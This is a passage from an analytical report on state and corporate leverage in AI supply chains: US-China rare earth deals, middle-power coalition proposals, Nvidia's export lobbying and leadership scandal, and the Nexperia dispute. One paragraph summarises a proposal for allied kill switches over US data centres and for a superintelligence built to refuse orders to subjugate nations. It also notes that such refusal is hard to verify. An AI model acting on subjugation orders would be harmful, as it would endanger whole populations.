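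At talks in Geneva in May, China agreed to lower its tariffs and drop its retaliation while the United States kept a baseline tariff, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). In *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a 'GREAT' Win*, Ticong (2025) reported a further deal in June, under which China would resume rare-earth exports and the United States would end some of its own export controls in exchange.

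The truce didn't last. On October 9, 2025, China extended its controls to more rare earths and added battery equipment and industrial diamonds. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff starting in November. On October 30, he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a new one-year truce. The main terms below come from Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

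| The United States agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|
| Cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20 to 10 percent | Pause the October controls for a year |
| Drop the planned 100 percent tariff | Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
| Suspend some other tariffs for another year | End its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm |
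| Withdraw a recent extension of its curbs on Chinese companies | Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans that season and at least 25 million a year for three years |

China also agreed to let the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plants resume shipments. The American tariff cut took effect on November 10, 2025, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025).

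The two governments described the minerals part of the deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. China announced only that it would pause the October measures, and Jackson noted that the April licensing rules appeared to remain. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) took this as a sign that China meant to keep a valuable bargaining chip.

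Events in 2026 support Semafor's reading. As the truce neared its end that November, China extended its pause on rare earth export curbs by only two months, to January 10, 2027. It also kept a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended for the same period, but continued to charge 10 percent. The United States suspended trade measures against Chinese shipping and extended 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said China still needed to fully keep its promises on minerals. A former senior official told the newspaper that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

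Two weeks later China also extended its November 2025 suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until January 27, 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointed out that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to the American military remains. The day after the announcement, US officials proposed a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

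Short extensions of the truce favour the side that controls the bottleneck. China can let a pause lapse without passing a new rule. Exporters still need licences in the meantime, so Chinese officials can also slow deliveries without formally breaking the truce. American manufacturers have to plan for both risks.

China made limited gains in Busan. Without the mineral controls, Trump would have had much less reason to halve one tariff and withdraw his newest curbs on Chinese companies. But the reported terms left the 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines in place, and China made concessions of its own. China used its minerals mostly to undo pressure the United States had applied within the previous year.

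### Why China could do what the Netherlands could not

The two countries are fairly close on the first condition. China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but mined only 60 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The National, so other countries have ore but lack refineries. Refineries take time to build. Trump had just signed supply deals with Australia and several Asian countries, but Semafor expected the new supplies to take years.

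Market share can't explain why China's two attempts turned out differently, because its share of gallium is even higher, at 99 percent. The design of the controls may explain part of the difference. The gallium ban applied only to the United States, so American buyers could hope to get gallium through other countries. The April licences applied to exports to all countries, which made resale harder to arrange, and the resulting shortage stopped assembly lines that voters and politicians could see.

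The larger differences are in the second and third conditions. Rare earths bring in little money compared with the cars and weapons that need them, so China gave up small sales to inflict large losses. The Dutch would have risked their most important technology company. China's refineries also don't appear to depend on any single American supplier, comparable to Cymer, whose refusal to sell would shut them down.

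China could also withstand escalation. It doesn't rely on the United States for its defence, and it had other ways to retaliate, including through its soybean purchases and its investigations of American chip firms. Trump's 100 percent tariff would have hurt Chinese exporters badly, but it would also have raised prices for American importers while the factories they supplied ran short of magnets. Because Chinese officials issue the licences themselves, no company could quietly get around the restrictions with official permission, as ASML did in 2023.

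This weakens the case for whole-chain dominance, at least in its strong form. The United States leads in chip design, software and cloud computing, but none of that gave it a supply of magnets. In both cases, the winner could withstand a round of retaliation. Controlling the rest of the chain gives the United States that capacity against a country like the Netherlands, whose bottleneck sits inside the chain. It gives much less against a country of China's size whose bottleneck lies upstream of American technology.

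### Proposals for middle powers

Governments in Europe and Asia had reason to study both outcomes, especially after Anthropic's models became unavailable in June 2026. In *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, Drezner quotes the political scientist Michael Beckley, who thinks middle powers have become more visible because they are more exposed, and that they have not become more powerful. Marks replies in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that the United States and China still rely on supply chains that others control at some points. Several authors have tried to devise a plan for using that reliance.

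The boldest proposal comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and expects other countries to lose most of their economic and military weight as a result. Because the United States wants help against China, Forethought proposes that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan keep supplying chips and diplomatic support in return for access to the best American models. If the United States refuses, it says, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, because a supplier with no other buyer cannot bargain.

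Forethought worries that the United States might break such a deal once it no longer needed allies. It therefore suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the allies lost access. Later, the allies would demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse orders to subjugate them. Forethought concedes that selling to China is far outside what politicians would now consider, and that checking whether an AI would refuse such orders is more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine.

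Forethought is right that an outside option would strengthen a country's bargaining position. But the option it picks, turning to China, is the one the United States has worked hardest to close. A country that took it would invite the escalation described in the third condition, and would depend on a government that has already cut off minerals during a dispute.

Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates in *The Moonshot* that a coalition of middle powers could build a leading AI model of its own for about \$500 billion over four years. That cost includes some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, and US officials could end the project by blocking them. To deter this, the coalition would threaten to withhold EUV machines and raw materials, plus memory if East Asian countries joined. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield".

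He agrees that chokepoints normally have limited use. He thinks this threat is more likely to work because several countries would make it together, and because it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as on the government. Nvidia can't make accelerators without those inputs and would lobby to keep the trade going. The demand is also small, because the United States only has to keep letting Nvidia sell. Many American officials might tolerate a project they expected to fail.

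Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he still preferred a trade in which countries build data centres for American AI companies and receive guaranteed access to their models. These contracts would give the companies a reason to oppose export restrictions in Washington. In an earlier essay, he advised countries such as Germany and Japan to concentrate on factories and robotics, which AI will need before it can produce much in the physical world.

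In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage, but argues that nobody has yet tried pooling chokepoints. As a cheaper first step, guywj proposes that middle powers combine theirs and ask only for access to American models. This would show them whether the coalition holds before they spend \$500 billion, and if it does, they could use it for the larger project.

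Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the most expensive parts of AI development, keep control over how they use it, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who runs the system. Brookings expects this to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which might come from a joint European bond, national funds and private investors. Governments would also commit part of their existing purchasing budgets to guarantee customers for new suppliers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, whereas the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Brookings advises against using lithography or memory to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid, and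 it sees mutual dependence as a reason for everyone to show restraint.

Brookings still expects the United States to retaliate, possibly through licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or chip tariffs. Its leading example shows how exposed the members would be. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

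Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of single bottlenecks. It offers middle powers four options: specialise in one part of the chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge between suppliers. It presents ASML as a source of bargaining power for the Netherlands, but the interviews with former officials give little reason to believe this.

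### Would joint action change the result?

A coalition of the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would easily meet the first condition, because it would control the supply of all EUV machines and most HBM, as well as many of the materials and tools that chipmakers use. It might also meet the second. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than \$700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and a good deal of that infrastructure would be useless without memory. The coalition's chip companies would lose their best customers, but the damage to the United States could well be greater.

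The third condition is harder to meet by adding members. European countries, Japan and South Korea all rely on American military protection, and combining their chokepoints doesn't change that. Leicht mentions that European governments could lose American intelligence sharing over Ukraine, for example. The United States could also split members off from the group one at a time.

Suppose three countries can win a concession worth 30 from the United States, or 10 each, through a joint threat that fails if any one of them leaves. The United States can offer one country 12 to leave. That country gains 2, the others get nothing, and the United States saves 18. Members could guard against this by paying deposits that they lose if they leave. Since the United States would pay up to 30 to avoid conceding 30, each deposit must exceed 20 to make leaving worth less than the 10 a country gets by staying.

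Leicht similarly suggests that members commit most of their money and talent at the start, with no way to take it back. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join on those terms, because each still hopes to negotiate a good deal of its own with the United States. Without South Korea the coalition would have almost no HBM, and without Japan it would lose much of its equipment and materials. The remaining members would again rely on ASML.

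Joint action would therefore help most with small demands. If the coalition only wants Nvidia to keep selling it chips, the United States would give up little by agreeing and risk a lot by refusing. If the coalition demanded that the United States slow its own AI development, a possibility Forethought raises, American officials would have a strong reason to offer members deals to leave.

### Pax Silica

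Many of the countries that such a coalition would need have already joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, after France had at first objected.

Pax Silica offers its members protection against the kind of pressure China applied in 2025, and the United States needs that protection as much as they do. If members build refineries and share supplies, a Chinese cutoff will do less harm. Brookings thinks the initiative can help in this way but notes that it also serves American aims in the rivalry with China.

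Membership in Pax Silica could make it harder for allies to organise separately. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. According to the draft, a country cannot sign the Pax Silica declaration and also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was apparently a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, because Kazakhstan had joined it and also signed Pax Silica. But the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could cover a group of middle powers unconnected to China.

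Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If the department sent and enforced it, Japan and South Korea might have to choose between American help against Chinese pressure and a coalition meant to protect them from American pressure.

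## Whether firms can steer the governments that regulate them: Nvidia, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia has influenced what the US government demands of it, whereas the cases so far mostly treat the government as if it decided its demands for itself and then looked for a way to get them met. US officials can stop Nvidia from exporting its accelerators, but this legal power gives them little leverage if the company shapes how they use it. Nvidia's influence is also of little use to it if it can disappear within weeks. The company won several concessions in 2025 and lost much of what it had gained in November 2026. Its chips were still as scarce as ever, so the timing helps show what its influence had depended on.

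### Paying for permission to sell

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring export licences for the H20, a weaker accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The administration relented that summer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

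The next concession, in December 2025, was larger. President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much faster chip, if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that officials could collect the money as an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

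A revenue share resembles the demand that a government can make by threatening a veto, as in the bargaining example in the second section. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so it kept about \$75 of every \$100 in sales after production costs. If its Chinese sales earned the same margin and Nvidia paid the whole share itself, the sums would be:

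| Per \$100 of sales in China | No share | 15 percent | 25 percent | Sale refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross profit | \$75 | \$60 | \$50 | \$0 |
| US government's share | \$0 | \$15 | \$25 | \$0 |

Nvidia was better off paying either share than losing the sales, unless it could sell the same chips elsewhere. Huang had persuaded the government to allow the sales in return for a share of the revenue, which fits Wagner's argument that influence has a price. The arrangement also gave the government a financial reason to keep approving sales. At 25 percent, quarterly Chinese sales of \$2.4 billion would bring in about \$600 million.

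The Commerce Department set out the terms in a rule published on January 15, 2026. Officials would now judge each H200 application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.

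### How the GAIN AI Act disappeared

Some members of Congress wanted a firmer guarantee for American buyers. Republican senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before any could go to China. Its supporters tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Measures in that bill are hard to vote down, so opponents try to remove them before the vote.

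Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure and had the White House's support, Bloomberg's Eastland reports. The campaign's main target, Banks, later claimed that Nvidia had spent \$5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Even if the figure is right, it is only about 0.2 percent of what Nvidia later took in from licensed chip sales to China in a single quarter. Huang also met Trump, and the measure was dropped from the final text, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Trump signed the defence bill on December 18, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

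Nvidia won less than it appeared to, because the January rule limited quantities and protected American supply, which was part of what Banks had wanted. But the administration could rewrite the rule without Congress, which it could not do with a law, and Nvidia had much better access to the administration than to Congress.

### Beijing's restraint on purchases

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government wanted such companies to use domestic processors, and it restricted imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been about a sixth of the number held in Hong Kong.

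Nvidia sold \$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its revenue. The figure covers all its Hopper data-centre chips, including the H200. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought China had largely refused delivery of the H200 (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

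Nvidia had spent months persuading the US government to let it sell chips to China, then found that the Chinese government could block the sales too. Friendship with Trump did not help in Beijing. The quality of the chips did not help either, because Chinese officials were willing to let their own companies go without them to help domestic chipmakers.

### Eleven days without Huang

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company described in the third section, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads the inquiry. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators later quoted that claim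 back to him.

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing denies. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued rules against Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

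The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Nvidia may have wanted to reassure regulators, but it also had little to lose because so many chips were stuck in Hong Kong. Its chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

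Six days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang as CEO. Trump had publicly called for Huang's return, and Nvidia's shares rose 33 percent on the news, according to *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (The Korea Times, 2026). The board said that senior US officials had given it information and that it saw no risk to national security. Huang disclosed at a hearing that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to the directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump told CNBC more bluntly, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

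Trump may be taking too much credit for Huang's return. An open letter calling for it drew more than 200,000 signatures, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026), and investors wanted him back too. But if Trump's pressure did matter, the government was now influencing the firm, even though US law gives the president no say in who runs Nvidia. Huang told senators he did not believe Trump expected anything in return, but a chief executive who may owe his job to the president is less able to refuse him later.

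### The hearings and the change on chip tracking

Members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. They questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day and said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). On December 3 Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

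He told the senators he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. The denial may not settle the legal question, because export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge the same as having it.

The committee was also investigating the government. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

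Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia had changed its position on tracking chips. An industry group that includes the company had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where a chip is. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also endorsed the new remote-access rules and said it trusted Congress to limit which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many.

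It is uncertain how much the change will achieve. Fleet Intelligence monitors just over 100,000 data-centre chips, about half a percent of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what it will do to customers who fail to comply. The company also had a commercial reason to move early. If Congress is going to require tracking, Nvidia would presumably prefer officials to accept software it already controls.

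### Three bills in the defence package

Congress was by then close to passing three measures that would restrict the chip trade with China.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips of Blackwell calibre to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress power to block export licences; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Nvidia, AMD and overseas data centres |
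| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Chip designers and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Have US officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools for China, then impose American controls abroad | ASML, Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers |

The AI Overwatch Act would have Congress treat sales of advanced chips somewhat like sales of weapons. Trump has already refused to let China buy Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, so for those chips the act would turn his current policy into law and make it harder for him to reverse. The act's power over licences matters more for chips such as the H200, which the administration has been approving case by case.

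The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose the tracking method. A location check could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was in Shanghai, but not who was renting it over the internet. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act address such rentals.

The MATCH Act would make American officials seek an agreement with governments such as the Dutch before acting alone, much as they did over ASML's machines in 2022 and 2023. But unlike then, the officials would have to impose controls if they got no agreement, and could no longer hold back out of regard for an ally. An earlier version of the bill barred foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest one would let them do so with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

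On December 3, shortly before Huang's public testimony, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding all three bills to the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. As of December 4, negotiators had yet to publish the package's final text, which both chambers still had to pass and Trump had to sign. The final vote in the House may be close, since the House passed its own version in July by only 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

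A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending too much to refuse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

### Why Nvidia had succeeded before

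Nvidia's earlier success has three plausible explanations. It controlled a scarce input, its chief executive had access to the president, and it persuaded officials that keeping it out of China would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set global standards.

These explanations overlap, since a president has more reason to take calls from the head of a company everyone depends on. But they lead to different expectations for November 2026.

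| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Nvidia keeps its influence while its chips are scarce | Chips stayed scarce, and Nvidia lost ground |
| Access to the president | Nvidia does well where Trump decides and badly where others do | Trump backed Huang's return, while Congress advanced the bills |
| The Huawei argument | Nvidia keeps its influence unless the facts about Huawei change | Lawmakers moved without any such change |

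Scarcity explains the least about Nvidia's influence. The company's revenue in the quarter before Huang resigned was \$115.8 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier. There is no sign that it ever threatened to withhold chips from American buyers to get its way. It wanted permission to sell more chips, and during a shortage that request invites the objection behind the GAIN AI Act, that every chip sent to China is one an American company could have bought.

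Scarcity did make Nvidia harder to hurt. Kress said the new rules on remote access would not prevent strong results, because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. The investment bank Jefferies, however, forecast that the rules could cost Nvidia \$44 billion to \$62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year, about 10 to 14 percent of a year's data-centre sales at the latest quarterly rate. If Kress is right, the government can do Nvidia little financial harm by closing the Chinese market, though Nvidia still has to obey the rules.

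The Huawei argument also seems to have mattered less than its prominence suggested, although the scandal had no bearing on whether it was true. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler had used a version of it to defend the H200 decision, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, but it may have served mainly as a public justification for something Trump was already willing to do. China's import limits also weakened the argument, because they already protected Huawei by keeping most H200s out. Whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking over a longer period is a separate question.

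Access to the president is the explanation for Nvidia's influence that fits the record best. The removal of the GAIN AI Act and the clearance of the H200 both went through the White House. Warren has pointed to \$1 million that she said Huang gave to Trump's inauguration, another \$1 million for a dinner with Trump, and a \$25 million pledge from Nvidia towards a White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks said the ballroom gift came months before the H200 approval. The timing doesn't prove that the money bought the decision. Even when Nvidia's access was at its height, the administration turned down its request to sell Blackwell chips to China.

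Trump still supported Huang in late 2026, but his support was worth much less. The three bills survived the same stage of negotiation at which the White House had helped remove the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that White House officials had even added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. Trump could help Huang get his job back, but he either could not or would not keep Congress from tightening the rules.

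In November 2026 the Democrats also won control of both chambers of Congress, partly by campaigning against the AI industry and its data centres. This gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January. The bills were already candidates for the defence package before Huang resigned, as Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10. Some of them might have passed without the scandal, so it is hard to say how much it hurt Nvidia. But scarcity did not protect the company from either the scandal or the election.

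### Which part of the government decides

Parts of the American government disagreed over Nvidia's sales. Trump wanted to approve some sales and take a share of the revenue, while leading members of both parties in Congress wanted fixed limits. The Commerce Department wrote the rule that allowed H200 sales. The Treasury secretary had complained about Commerce's delay over Megaspeed, and the Treasury joined the National Security Council in directing Commerce officials to issue the remote-access rules.

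These divisions helped Nvidia block proposals. A proposal such as the GAIN AI Act needs support at every stage, so one powerful ally at one stage can be enough to kill it. But to sell chips to China, Nvidia needs the Commerce Department to grant a licence, Congress not to forbid the sale, and Beijing to let the chips in. It had the first two for most of 2026 and still sold few chips there.

Export licensing suited Nvidia because it left the American decision to a few people around the president. The three bills would give Congress much more say in it, so Nvidia would have to persuade many more people and could lose their support at any election. The Business Times argues that Nvidia could not lobby its way around the resulting licence reviews, but that seems too strong, since Nvidia also lobbied Congress successfully in 2025 and the toolmakers got the MATCH Act softened even during the scandal.

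The Commerce Department would also still be responsible for enforcement. Both parties say its export control office has too few experts, and its leaders would be carrying out laws that Trump has yet to endorse.

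## Whether a government can take over production or stop it

Export controls, tariffs and subsidies all leave a firm running its own factories. In a serious crisis, a government might go further and take over the factories or order them to stop production. People who expect states to win any real confrontation with chipmakers usually have one of these powers in mind. The best recent test of a takeover is the case of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes no AI chips.

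### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia mass-produces transistors and other simple chips for cars, phones and solar panels. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, but about 70 percent of its shipments used to come from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

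On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of its chips, but it left normal production to the company, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). This was narrower than the seizure that press reports described. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans said he acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own. Zhang, who also founded Wingtech, denies the allegations.

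American export controls were also involved. A new US rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to companies it owned, and Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia count as fully Dutch and escape the restrictions. Karremans acted one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that US officials had threatened to blacklist Nexperia unless the Dutch ousted its Chinese owner. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The timing makes some American influence likely, though the ministry may also have been worried about the transfers.

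Some of Nexperia's directors had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. In October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Dutch ministers describe these measures as entirely separate from their own order, but the government told parliament that it had joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests.

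### China's response and the effect on carmakers

China then imposed export controls on every Nexperia site in the country, and chips stopped leaving Dongguan. On October 18 the Chinese unit told its staff to take instructions only from managers in China, as Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reported. Nexperia accuses the unit of misappropriating company seals, which Chinese companies use to sign contracts, and of telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. The Dutch head office could still withhold the wafers that the Dongguan plant turned into finished chips. On October 29 it announced that it had stopped supplying them because the Chinese unit was refusing to pay.

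Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Lack of a transistor disrupted Honda's production, just as lack of a metal disrupted the chipmaker's in the second section's example. Honda halted its plant in Mexico on October 28 and adjusted production in the United States and Canada, according to Reuters' *Honda Resumes Normal N. America Production* (2025). Its worldwide output in November was 33.7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers' Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025). Honda also cut its forecast of annual operating profit from 700 billion yen to 550 billion, partly because of the shortage, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025).

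After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, China eased the export ban. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill. Nexperia must still tell the minister about certain transfers, according to *Government intervention*, an analysis by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff.

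Zheng (2025), in *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*, pointed out that the court's measures still applied after the government lifted its order, although some headlines said Wingtech had its company back. A minister can give up his own order in a negotiation, but not a ruling by an independent court. China's pressure therefore removed only the order, which was half of what Wingtech objected to.

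### Two companies under one name

In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of Nexperia's management and kept its measures in place. It found indications that Zhang, under threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal stresses that the shares still belong to Wingtech's holding company, which has temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

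By then the Chinese unit was looking for other wafer suppliers, and it has since been qualifying Chinese ones. Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, wrote that the company might soon run separate Chinese and European supply chains. Nexperia's head office planned to expand its plants outside China during 2026.

The two sides have also gone to court in both countries. The moves below are reported in Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026), Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) and Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

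| 2026 | In Dutch courts | In Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Wingtech sues Nexperia and three executives for 8 billion yuan |
| August | | A court freezes Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 |
| Early November | Nexperia sues Wingtech for \$2 billion and wins an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU | A court bars the transfer of Nexperia's shares and some of its intellectual property |
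| Mid-November | The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million | |

Wingtech says the latest Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech also rejected a plan from the court-appointed managers that would have let it keep Nexperia's Chinese business while outside investors took majority control of the rest.

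Dutch law did hurt Wingtech. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93 percent lower than a year earlier, and its auditor couldn't verify 57 percent of its assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech can't access. The Dutch court could remove a chief executive and reassign votes because Dutch law governs both. But it can't enforce its orders at the plant in Dongguan, where the managers, bank accounts and export permits are under Chinese authority. Nexperia's head office says it has no control over the Chinese businesses.

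The same limit would apply to companies that supply AI:

| Takeover | What the government would hold | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| United States takes Nvidia | Chip designs, software and American staff | Any factory that makes the chips |
| South Korea takes SK Hynix | The Korean memory fabs | The Chinese plants |
| Taiwan takes TSMC | Most of the fabs for advanced chips | The fabs in Arizona and other countries |
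| Netherlands takes ASML | Final assembly of EUV machines | The American plant that builds their light sources |

Taiwan would gain the most from taking over TSMC because so much of the company's production is there, but it also has the least reason to try, since TSMC is its most valuable company.

### Why an advanced fab is hard to run by order

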